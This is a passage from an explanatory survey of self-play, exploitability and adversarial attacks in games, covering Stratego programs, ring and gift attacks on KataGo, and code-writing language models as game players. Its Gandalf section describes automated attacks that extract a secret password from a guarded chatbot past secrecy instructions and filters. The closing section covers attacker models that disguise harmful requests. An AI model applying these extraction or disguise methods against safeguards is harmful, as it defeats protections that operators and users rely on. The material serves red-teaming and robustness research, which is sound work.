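In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Perolat and colleagues used R-NaD to train DeepNash, a Stratego program that does not search during play. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and placed third in the site's rankings.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that DeepNash's test against human Stratego players on Gravon was easier than it sounds. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, but most of the top-ranked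 players it met beat it.

Ataraxos's developers also trained it by plain self-play, with strong regularisation and large updates at first, then weaker regularisation and smaller updates later. They compare the policy's randomness to an energy reserve. When they reduced the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost its ability to learn and often became easy to exploit.

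During a game, Ataraxos uses a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It plays out each candidate move from about 1,000 such guesses, up to 40 moves ahead, and then applies one more MMD update to the current decision. This update also needs the penalty that keeps the policy close to the trained network. Search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218 with the penalty but lowered it to 1733 without it, because the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

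In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him and earned extra money for wins and draws, so the match was a better test of robustness than DeepNash's games against humans. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Neither result includes a measurement of exploitability, and 20 games gave Niemeijer little opportunity to find a rare weakness.

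### What is left of the case for averages and populations

Hidden information is no longer a good reason to avoid self-play, although the traditional argument for the game-theoretic methods was that plain self-play can't be trusted when players have it. For a two-player zero-sum game with a limited set of actions, a carefully tuned policy-gradient method with enough entropy now looks like the better first choice. It is simpler and has usually produced less exploitable policies for the same amount of training. Tuning matters because the theory of why regularisation works covers exact updates in small games and gives little guidance on which settings a neural network needs.

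Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a pool of opponents is still necessary in a large game. Generals.io is a strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map. Their program trained only against its current self, using PPO with an entropy bonus, for a week on four graphics processors. It then ranked first on the public ladder for ten consecutive weeks and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It evidently did not need a pool of opponents to reach that level, although it still lost about a quarter of its games to the first player and over a third to the second.

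Regularised self-play can still use a mild form of averaging. Straka and colleagues found that a running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights, and in Ataraxos such an average performed at least as well and varied less between runs. Weight averaging mostly smooths out the noise of individual updates. It blends the weights of recent networks into a single policy, which is different from the average strategy of fictitious play, and it has no convergence theorem.

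Populations also have advantages that the exploitability comparison doesn't measure. They can win more from weak opponents, as PSRO did on Leduc poker. They can also include agents that look for weaknesses in the others during training, as AlphaStar's exploiters did, whereas a single regularised learner has no separate agents testing it.

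## Adversarial strategies against superhuman Go programs

Researchers can also look for weaknesses after training ends by freezing the program and training another agent against it. This is the same search that gives a lower bound on exploitability. The frozen program is called the victim, and the agent that learns to beat only that program is called an adversarial policy, or attacker.

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots in this way. Bansal and colleagues had trained the robots by self-play, and an attacker could often win just by causing small changes in the victim's movements. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that the robots performed below human level, so they may have lost simply because they weren't very capable. Go offered a harder test because its best programs are stronger than any human.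 In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

### How the attack works

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it.

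KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests likely moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores where those moves lead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Without search, KataGo plays directly from the network's suggestions.

Wang and colleagues trained their attackers with a modified version of the same procedure:

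- The attacker plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.
- When the attacker's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it takes the move from KataGo's network. An ordinary search would use the attacker's own network for both sides.
- The attacker starts with random weights, so it would lose almost every game against the full program. It begins with early versions of KataGo and moves on to later ones as its win rate rises. Finally it plays the latest version with more and more search.

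The attacker's designers must be able to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, but they don't need its weights. The model of KataGo in the second step is crude because it leaves out KataGo's search. A more accurate version simulates that search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The crude version was good enough, even against victims that searched.

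A program that was better at Go would beat KataGo without revealing any particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and that player beats the attacker.

### Passing too early

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimate went into training KataGo.

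This attack exploits a technicality in scoring. The attacker secures one corner and leaves a few stones scattered around KataGo's much larger area. Human players would normally agree that those stones are dead and remove them. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained and configured to use, the stones stay on the board, and KataGo gets no points for the empty area around them. When KataGo passes too early, the attacker also passes, which ends the game with the attacker ahead.

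The attacker had trained only against KataGo without search. When KataGo used 8 visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, but it was 88% when the attacker used the more accurate model of KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

### Capturing a ring of stones

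Repeating the attack on the patched program revealed a more serious weakness. The new attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time and loses all of it, which decides the game. A human could easily prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

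The attack also works on the unpatched program:

| KataGo's search | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1,000 | 100% |
| **4,096 visits** | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| **1 million visits** | 50 | 82% |
| **10 million visits** | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates are uncertain by 11 or 12 percentage points because they come from only 50 games each, but more search clearly reduces KataGo's vulnerability without eliminating it. The attacker used only 600 visits, and giving it more visits didn't help.

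If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the attacker played each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.95. In a game like Go, the amount of computation needed to find the exploit is more informative than exploitability. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, while Tseng and colleagues, using a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation, give 10%.

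Timbers and colleagues independently used a similar method on a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which KataGo's design is based. Their attacker won 90% of games when the victim didn't search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

### Other programs and human attackers

The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. This fits poorly with the spinning-top picture, in which cycles become rarer as players get stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues' method of sorting strategies into layers would put all three players in the same layer if it were applied to them alone. Their samples of agents probably did not include a specialised attacker.

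Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponents' moves.

People transferred the attack far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

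Pelrine even won after giving the KataGo bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, Shin won the deciding game by playing solidly and avoiding fights. KataGo had only 20 seconds a move.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program against the ring attack in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program. They wanted a program that doesn't make blunders an ordinary human player would avoid, takes a lot of compute to attack, and can overcome an attack by searching more.

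None of the defences met these standards. The table shows how often the new attackers won at three levels of victim search. The last column gives the computation used to train each attacker, including any older attacker it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the victim.

| Victim and attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, December 2023: gift attack** | 91% | – | – | 6% |
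| **KataGo, December 2023: ring attack** | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| **KataGo, May 2024: larger ring** | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| **Nine-round victim: ninth attacker** | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| **Nine-round victim: separate attacker 1** | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| **Nine-round victim: separate attacker 2** | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| **Vision transformer: ring attack** | – | – | 78% | 467% |

### Training on attack positions

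Wu defended KataGo by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way. He later added other ring positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 test games against KataGo playing with only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the same attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended networks. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but built them slightly differently.

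Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions, which had received more than twice as much of this defensive training. For one attack, they went back to an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the ring strategy, hoping to find a new one. This attacker learned what they call the gift attack. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as an input. Tseng and colleagues note that the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

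The gift attacker also exploited a flaw in its training setup. Games stopped at a move limit and the program scored them as they stood, so the attacker learned to prolong games until 59% reached the limit. Counting these games as losses cut the share to 22%, and penalising them more heavily than ordinary losses eliminated the problem.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a new ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker from 2023 for only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of KataGo's training. The resulting attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring, won 75% of its games against the May version.

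### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A natural response is to keep training the victim and the attacker in turn until there are no attacks left to find. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds, starting from the original KataGo network and the original ring attacker. In each round, they first trained the victim, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then trained the attacker against the improved victim.

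Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Over all nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282. In the second round, the figures were 439 and 16. At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against more than 95% of the time, although it rarely reached 100%.

The process didn't cycle. With enough search, each victim usually beat all the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. The attackers also beat the earlier victims. Yet the ninth attacker won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits. All nine attackers captured rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the group inside them. A human who knows how to stop one of these attacks can stop the others, but the victims had to learn each variation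 separately.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played against the intermediate victims. Both found new ring attacks that won most games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096, and more training didn't help. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended network, so the nine rounds gave some protection, at least against attackers trained with less compute. The rounds also seem to have weakened the program somewhat in ordinary play, because the undefended network won 66% of its games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits.

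### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the ring attack probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from nearby points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups.

Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which every point can exchange information directly with every other. It learned only from its own games, so it couldn't have picked up the weakness from KataGo's games. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top professionals, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes as "just shy of superhuman".

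The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against this transformer-based program at 512 visits. After further training against it, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker's total training used 467% as much compute as the victim's, mostly because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo. Adapting the existing attacker took about 410 GPU-days.

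### Work since 2025

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network with transformer layers between convolutional ones. They started 720 games from positions in which the original attacker had already set up a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed network.

This suggests that network design matters, but it doesn't show that the mixed network is robust. Ju and colleagues tested it only against the original attacker, which had trained against KataGo. The vision transformer also looked almost immune to that attacker until Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker against it.

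KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that the 2026 network is significantly stronger and misreads complicated fights less often. There doesn't seem to be a published test of it against newly trained attackers. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved".

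Outside Go, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks agents in settings with several parties and likewise finds that retraining the victim on the attack is not an adequate defence.

### Why the programs fail

One explanation for these weaknesses is that ordinary self-play, unlike fictitious play, was never guaranteed to produce unexploitable play. If so, programs trained this way should have weaknesses whatever network they use, and the weaknesses should be of several unrelated kinds. The evidence fits both predictions, since the transformer was vulnerable too and the passing and gift attacks have nothing to do with rings. But this explanation doesn't account for why so many programs share the same weakness.

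Another explanation is that the networks can't represent rings properly. Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence for this by comparing KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, with a ring complete in one and open in the other. The differences in activity were concentrated in a few channels of one layer, and defensive training changed the same channels. Convolution is not a necessary cause, because Tseng and colleagues found that a transformer was vulnerable too, although a much deeper transformer or another design might still solve the problem.

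The third explanation is that the training games contain too few rings. Suppose KataGo's network wrongly judges a ring to be safe. In self-play, the opponent uses the same network, so it won't try to capture the ring, and the game will end without exposing the mistake. Wu adds that a common rule of thumb for whether a group is safe works for ordinary groups but fails for some that loop back on themselves. A network that rarely sees such loops is unlikely to learn the exception. This explanation predicts that adding examples will fix the positions they cover, which is what happened.

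Ju and colleagues' results suggest that Go programs can develop this weakness without self-play. Their convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players, and still lost most of the games that started with a ring. Human games presumably contain few such rings too. However, the network was much weaker than KataGo, so it may have lost some of those games for other reasons.

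A lack of examples can't fully explain the failures, because the defended programs were trained on many rings and still failed on new ones. According to Wu, fights between groups vary in too many ways to cover with examples. The outcome can depend on the size of each group, the empty points around it, the space inside it, and whether three or four groups are involved at once. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while the networks seem to need examples of each variation. The most plausible explanation is therefore that training examples are rare and the networks generalise poorly. Self-play doesn't reliably correct either problem.

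### Whether a population would help

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest population methods, such as PSRO and AlphaStar's league, and regularised methods, like the one behind DeepNash, as possible defences. No one appears to have published a test of any of these on a superhuman Go program. In 2022, Czempin and Gleave studied population-based training as a way to reduce exploitability, but not in Go.

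The nine-round experiment is the closest substitute, and it suggests that keeping old attackers wouldn't be enough. The final victim could already beat all the attackers it had trained against, but it lacked practice against attacks that nobody had found yet. A population would therefore have to produce a wider variety of attackers, and do so with little compute. Each attacker in the experiment took about 570 GPU-days on average. At that rate, 100 rounds would take 57,000 GPU-days, more than twice as much as training the original KataGo network.

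Tseng and colleagues propose finding attacks more efficiently or making victims generalise better from the attacks they see. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning after release, so that it can adapt while an attacker is still searching for an exploit. That would remove the frozen target these attacks depend on, but an opponent who can predict the updates can still exploit a victim that keeps learning.

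## Foundation models that write strategies as code

The Go experiments suggest that a defender needs practice against varied attackers, and that finding each one by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. A foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) might generate varied attackers faster. In foundation-model self-play, every strategy is a short computer program. A language model reads the competing programs and the score of their match, then writes a new program for one side.

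### Searching over programs

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, so it can get stuck when every small change makes play worse. A language model can switch to a different kind of strategy in one step. It might replace a program that drives in circles with one that plans by tree search, or with one that contains its own learning algorithm. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, introduced the approach hoping that such jumps would produce more varied and stronger play.

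The jumps depend on what the model already knows about programming and games. When Dharna and colleagues tried to evolve programs for a pursuit game without a language model, random edits to the text never produced a program that ran. With edits designed by hand for this game, about half of the programs ran, but they were so alike that even after 100,000 rounds they filled at most 4 of the 625 cells on a map that groups programs by similarity.

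This prior knowledge may also limit the search. The ring attack on KataGo came from an attacker that started with random weights, and it isn't clear that a model trained on human writing would have proposed it.

### Vanilla, novelty-search and quality-diversity self-play

The vanilla version keeps one program per side and starts from simple hand-written ones. The language model is given both programs and their score, rewrites one to do better, and then does the same for the other side. In PSRO's terms this is iterated best response, since each new program responds only to the opponent's latest one, and nothing in the method prevents cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, the model may well be able to identify randomising as the equilibrium, but a program that randomises only breaks even against "always rock", while "always paper" wins.

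A similar method, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, also updates the two sides in turn. According to *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights in a Multi-UAV Aerial Base Station Game* (2026), it replaces the old program without checking that the new one earns more.

The other two versions keep an archive of programs for each side. Both write a new program in the same way:

1. Draw one program at random from each archive and play them against each other.
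2. Show the language model both programs, their score and a few similar programs from the archive, and ask for something different.
3. Have the model fix bugs until the new program runs.
4. Convert the program's text into an embedding, a list of 64 numbers that is similar for similar texts, and use it to find the nearest programs in the archive.
5. Ask the model whether the new program is really new compared with those neighbours.

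Novelty-search self-play adds a program to its archive if the program is judged to be new and discards it otherwise. It ignores performance and never removes programs. Quality-diversity self-play also adds every new program. If a program isn't new, it and its nearest neighbour play against the opposing archive, and only the better one stays.

The replacement rule comes from an older algorithm, MAP-Elites. In MAP-Elites, the designer chooses a few features of behaviour, such as how much a robot uses each leg, divides their possible values into cells, and keeps the best solution in each cell. Weak but unusual solutions survive because they compete only with similar ones. In the new version, the embedding and the language model's judgement replace the hand-chosen features.

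Quality-diversity self-play resembles PSRO in keeping a population on each side. Its replacement test uses the whole opposing archive, which is close to the equal weighting in fictitious play. But each new program responds to only one randomly drawn opponent, and the method never computes an equilibrium over the archive. It therefore has no convergence guarantee, and someone still has to choose which program or mixture of programs to deploy.

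Comparing the text of programs may also discard useful strategies. "Always rock" and "always paper" could differ by a single word. If the model rated them as too similar, the archive would keep only one, although the equilibrium includes both. The diversity measures that Balduzzi et al. and Perez Nieves et al. proposed for PSRO avoid this problem because they compare strategies by their wins and losses.

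As a control, Dharna and colleagues ran the vanilla version without scores. The language model saw only the previous program and had to write a new one.

### A pursuit game

The first test was a classic game in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader on an open plane. The pursuer moves 67% faster but can't turn sharply. An evader that survives n of the 1,000 time steps earns n/1000 and the pursuer earns the rest, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant. Each method used GPT-4o to write 250 programs per side, and each pairing played 100 games from random starting positions. Dharna and colleagues ran every method three times.

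The programs varied widely. Some pursuers predicted the evader's path with statistical filters, and some evaders steered around imaginary obstacles. The best pursuers planned ahead with tree search or a simulated evolution of possible moves, while the best evaders followed simple rules, such as estimating where the pursuer was heading and moving away from that point.

To measure both quality and variety, Dharna and colleagues placed every program on a 25 × 25 map according to its embedding. Each cell's score was the win rate of its best program against a shared set of opponents, and empty cells scored zero. Quality-diversity self-play had the highest average score across the map. The difference was statistically significant for evaders (p ≈ 0.02) but not for pursuers. The measure also favours quality-diversity self-play, because the map uses the same kind of embedding that the method uses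 to find a program's neighbours.

When the best programs from each method competed in a tournament, only quality-diversity self-play had both a strong pursuer and a strong evader, but the differences between champions were not statistically significant. Even the control condition, which received no scores, produced pursuers that beat two good hand-written ones. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned many suitable control methods from textbooks and public code. They didn't measure exploitability, for instance by training a new evader against each finished pursuer.

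### Guarding a password

The second game, Gandalf, is probably less familiar to language models. A chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini holds a secret password. An attacking program sends it one message, receives one reply and tries to work out the password from that reply. Seven fixed defenders add different protections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 300 attackers per method, and each attacker played ten rounds against each defender. The table gives the win rates of the attackers found, as medians over four runs:

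| Level | Protection | Quality-diversity | Novelty search | Vanilla | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **2** | Instructions to keep the password secret | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **3** | Filter that looks for the password in the reply | 70% | 25% | 70% | 15% |
| **4** | Second model that checks the reply | 70% | 80% | 60% | 15% |
| **5** | Keyword filter on the message | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0% |
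| **6** | Second model that checks the message | 90% | 75% | 60% | 0% |
| **7** | All four checks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This part of the experiment is the same kind of search as the attacks on KataGo, with a language model in place of reinforcement learning. It isn't self-play, because these defenders never change. Feedback mattered much more here than in the pursuit game, since the control never got past levels 5 and 6.

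To beat level 7, an attack has to disguise its purpose and also obtain the password in an altered form, and none did both. Attacks that passed the message checks disguised their purpose, but the password appeared openly in the reply. Attacks that passed the reply checks obtained the password in an altered form, but had to ask for it openly. This failed search for weaknesses is only modest evidence that level 7 is secure, especially because the models that wrote the attacks date from 2024. Dharna and colleagues expect more capable models to beat it.

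### Whether defence is easier

Dharna and colleagues then had each method write new defenders, starting from levels 3 to 6. They tested these defenders against 18 of the attackers they had already found, three for each beaten level. Within ten iterations, every method, including the control, had produced defenders that stopped all 18. They conclude that defence appears simpler than attack in this game, and that automated self-play would probably fix weaknesses as soon as it discovered them.

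The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a code-writing model can quickly patch attacks it already has examples of, because the 18 attackers couldn't adapt to the new defenders. In the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran in Go, defence also took far fewer resources than attack, yet new attackers kept winning. Easy patches are useful, but they don't show that the defender will eventually run out of weaknesses.

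This defensive task was also unusually easy. Level 7, which had already stopped every attacker, simply combines the checks of levels 3 to 6. A model that started from those four levels could succeed by combining them, which may be why the control did so well.

The safeguard against useless defenders was weak too. A defender that blocks every message would never lose, so each new defender had to answer six harmless questions, such as how to solve traffic in Los Angeles. But the published code of two defenders withholds any reply that contains two neighbouring letters of the password in the same order. If the password were "fishbone", these defenders would block any reply containing the word "is" or "on". A better test would let the attackers keep adapting and count how many ordinary questions the defenders still answer.

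### Programs that train against all their predecessors

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied cycling directly using Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory. Each warrior tries to crash the others and be the last one running. In every round, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly modifies warriors to find one that does well in a battle against the winners of earlier rounds, which stay unchanged. This resembles fictitious play, except that the new warrior faces all its predecessors in a single battle rather than one at a time.

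Training against a single opponent produced narrow specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists could beat or tie 96.3% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. The counter-strategies that Johanson and colleagues built for poker had the same weakness.

They then ran the method for many rounds from 96 different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written ones. The winners beat or tied a larger share of these as the rounds went on, and one warrior reached 84.5%. This share rose even when each new warrior trained only against the previous winner, so the changing opponents evidently helped even without a long history of past winners.

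Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer cycles, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when warriors trained against up to ten previous winners instead of one. This is partly true by construction, because there could be no cycles if every warrior beat all its predecessors. The early warriors never trained against the later ones, so the count doesn't measure how the final warrior would do against a new opponent built to beat it. The results against human-written warriors are better evidence of general skill, though they don't measure worst-case performance either.

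Within each round, the method kept a MAP-Elites archive that sorted warriors by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used. Removing the archive made the search less effective, especially in later rounds, which supports the idea that variety helps a language model find good programs.

Over the rounds, warriors from different runs of the experiment became more similar in how they performed against each human opponent, but the embeddings of their code stayed as varied as before. An archive based on code embeddings can therefore contain many programs that look different but play in much the same way.

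### A code-writing model inside PSRO

*Code-Space Response Oracles* comes from a team at Google DeepMind and uses more of the older theory. It keeps PSRO's population, payoff table and equilibrium weights, but a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes each new response as a program. The team compared three ways of doing this:

- **A single attempt.** The model writes one program from the rules of the game and information about the current opponents.
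- **Refinement.** If the program loses to the current mixture of opponents, the model sees the result and tries again, up to ten times.
- **AlphaEvolve.** This Google DeepMind system has a language model modify many programs in parallel and builds mostly on the ones that score well.

The main test was rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match, against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. Many of those programs have patterns that an opponent can learn to exploit. After 20 rounds, the equilibrium mixture of each population had these results, in points per match:

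| Method | Average result | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **AlphaEvolve** | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| **Refinement, shown the code of five opponents** | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| **Single attempt, shown descriptions of opponents** | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| **Single attempt, no information on opponents** | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| **PSRO with reinforcement learning** | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Information about the opponents had little effect on the average result of a single attempt but a very large effect on the worst result. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative because the reinforcement-learning version of PSRO was a weak baseline. It lost 109 points on average, while a player who chooses at random would break even.

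The choice of which opponents to show the model also mattered. The equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program. A model shown only that program could write a narrow response, which is the overfitting that Lanctot and colleagues had warned about in double oracle. With refinement and source code, the loss to the worst opponent was 183 when the model was shown only opponents that met a minimum weight, compared with 38 when it was shown the top five. But with descriptions instead of code, showing the top five gave the worse result, 185 compared with 137. The results also varied a lot between runs, so the evidence for the overfitting explanation is mixed.

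The team calls a program's largest loss to any opponent its "exploitability", but this covers only the 43 programs in the test, so true exploitability is probably much higher. The program with the best average result combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next throw, gives far more weight to those that have worked recently, and plays the move that beats the prediction. It randomises only to break ties. Readable code makes a strategy easier to check, but anyone with a copy of this program could run it alongside the match and predict most of its throws, just as an opponent can run fictitious play one step ahead of a live learner.

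A second test used 100-hand matches of Leduc poker. The AlphaEvolve version lost 4.4 per match to a near-equilibrium player, compared with 19.6 for single attempts and 58.4 for PSRO with reinforcement learning. Against a player who always calls, it won 110, while the near-equilibrium player won 62. Its program estimates how often the opponent folds, so it stops bluffing against someone who never folds.

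The small loss is weak evidence of the robustness the team sees in it, because a near-equilibrium player doesn't adjust its play to exploit opponents. The large win against the caller is more convincing evidence that such programs can adapt to weak opponents.

### Letting a model redesign the solver

In the work so far, language models write strategies that people use inside a fixed training method. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite parts of the training method itself. One search changed how counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) updates its regret totals, chooses actions and averages strategies. The other changed how PSRO weights its population during training and in the final evaluation.

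AlphaEvolve scored each candidate by its exact exploitability on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel with four cards and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. The researchers then tested the winning designs on 14 other games. The PSRO experiments used exact payoffs and exact best responses, which removed noise from reinforcement learning.

Compared with seven existing versions of CFR, the evolved version had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games after 1,000 iterations. It was complicated, so the researchers removed parts one at a time to see which were necessary. Some parts helped mainly on the four training games. For example, removing the part that tracks how much regrets fluctuate raised exploitability about sevenfold on a typical training game but only 7% on a typical test game.

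They kept three ideas and built a simpler version called WOP-CFR. Let R be an action's running total of regret and r its newest regret. At iteration t, the new total is

dR + r,

where d = t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1) if R is positive or zero, and d = t^(−0.1)/(t^(−0.1) + 1) if R is negative. At iteration 1,000, a positive total keeps 99.997% of its value, while a negative total keeps only a third. An action that did badly in the past can therefore return quickly once it starts doing well. CFR+ achieves something similar by resetting negative totals to zero.

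The next strategy also assumes that the newest regrets will partly repeat. With R as the updated total, it plays each action in proportion to

max(0, dR + r/(1 + t/100))^1.5.

Finally, the average strategy ignores the first 500 iterations, when play is still erratic, and gives later ones more weight. In the original design, removing this delay made exploitability about 100 times higher on a typical test game. A delay of 500 suits a test of 1,000 iterations, but shorter or longer runs might need a different delay.

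WOP-CFR was about six times as exploitable as the original on a typical training game but 24% less exploitable on a typical test game. The evolved design had clearly overfitted to its training games, but much of its gain carried over to other games.

The PSRO search had a similar outcome. The evolved weighting rule was among the best three methods on every game. A simpler version, PM-PSRO, compares each policy's payoff with the population average and gives weight only to policies whose running total is above average. PM-PSRO was about 9% more exploitable than the evolved rule on a typical training game but 13% less exploitable on a typical test game.

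The 14 test games were unseen, but eleven are variants of poker, Goofspiel or Liar's Dice and so belong to the same families as the training games. The researchers also used results on the test games when they decided what to remove, which gives the simplified versions a small advantage there. In a more independent check on thousands of random games with three to five players, both PSRO rules ended with lower exploitability than every established rule in the comparison, in every size of game tested.

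None of these methods has a proof of convergence, and each design came from a single evolutionary run. The largest game had about 348,000 information states, so it isn't clear whether the new PSRO rules would help when each response is an imperfect neural network or program.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to the search a program runs during play. AlphaZero-style programs normally use a search rule called PUCT. On Leduc poker, the evolved search procedure was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than PUCT was with 1,000, although low exploitability had not been a goal of the evolution. Another evolved component infers the opponent's hidden cards from their actions, so a worst-case opponent could use those actions to deceive the program.

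## Language models trained as attacker and defender

In the password-guarding game, a language model wrote the attacks and defences, but its weights never changed. Self-play can also train language models, to make a chatbot harder to trick into giving harmful answers. Developers usually collect attacks on a finished model, train it to resist them, and then repeat the process. Each round therefore trains the model against attacks on an older version of itself.

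### Safety training as a zero-sum game

An attacker writes a prompt x, a defender writes an answer y, and a judge, usually another language model, gives the pair a score r(x, y). An unsafe answer scores −1, a plain refusal 0, and a safe and helpful answer up to 1. The defender tries to maximise the average score and the attacker tries to minimise it, so the game is zero-sum.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained models to play a version of this game against themselves. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles:

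1. As the attacker, the model receives a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless. It disguises a harmful request and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
2. As the defender, the same model answers the rewritten request.
3. The judge decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
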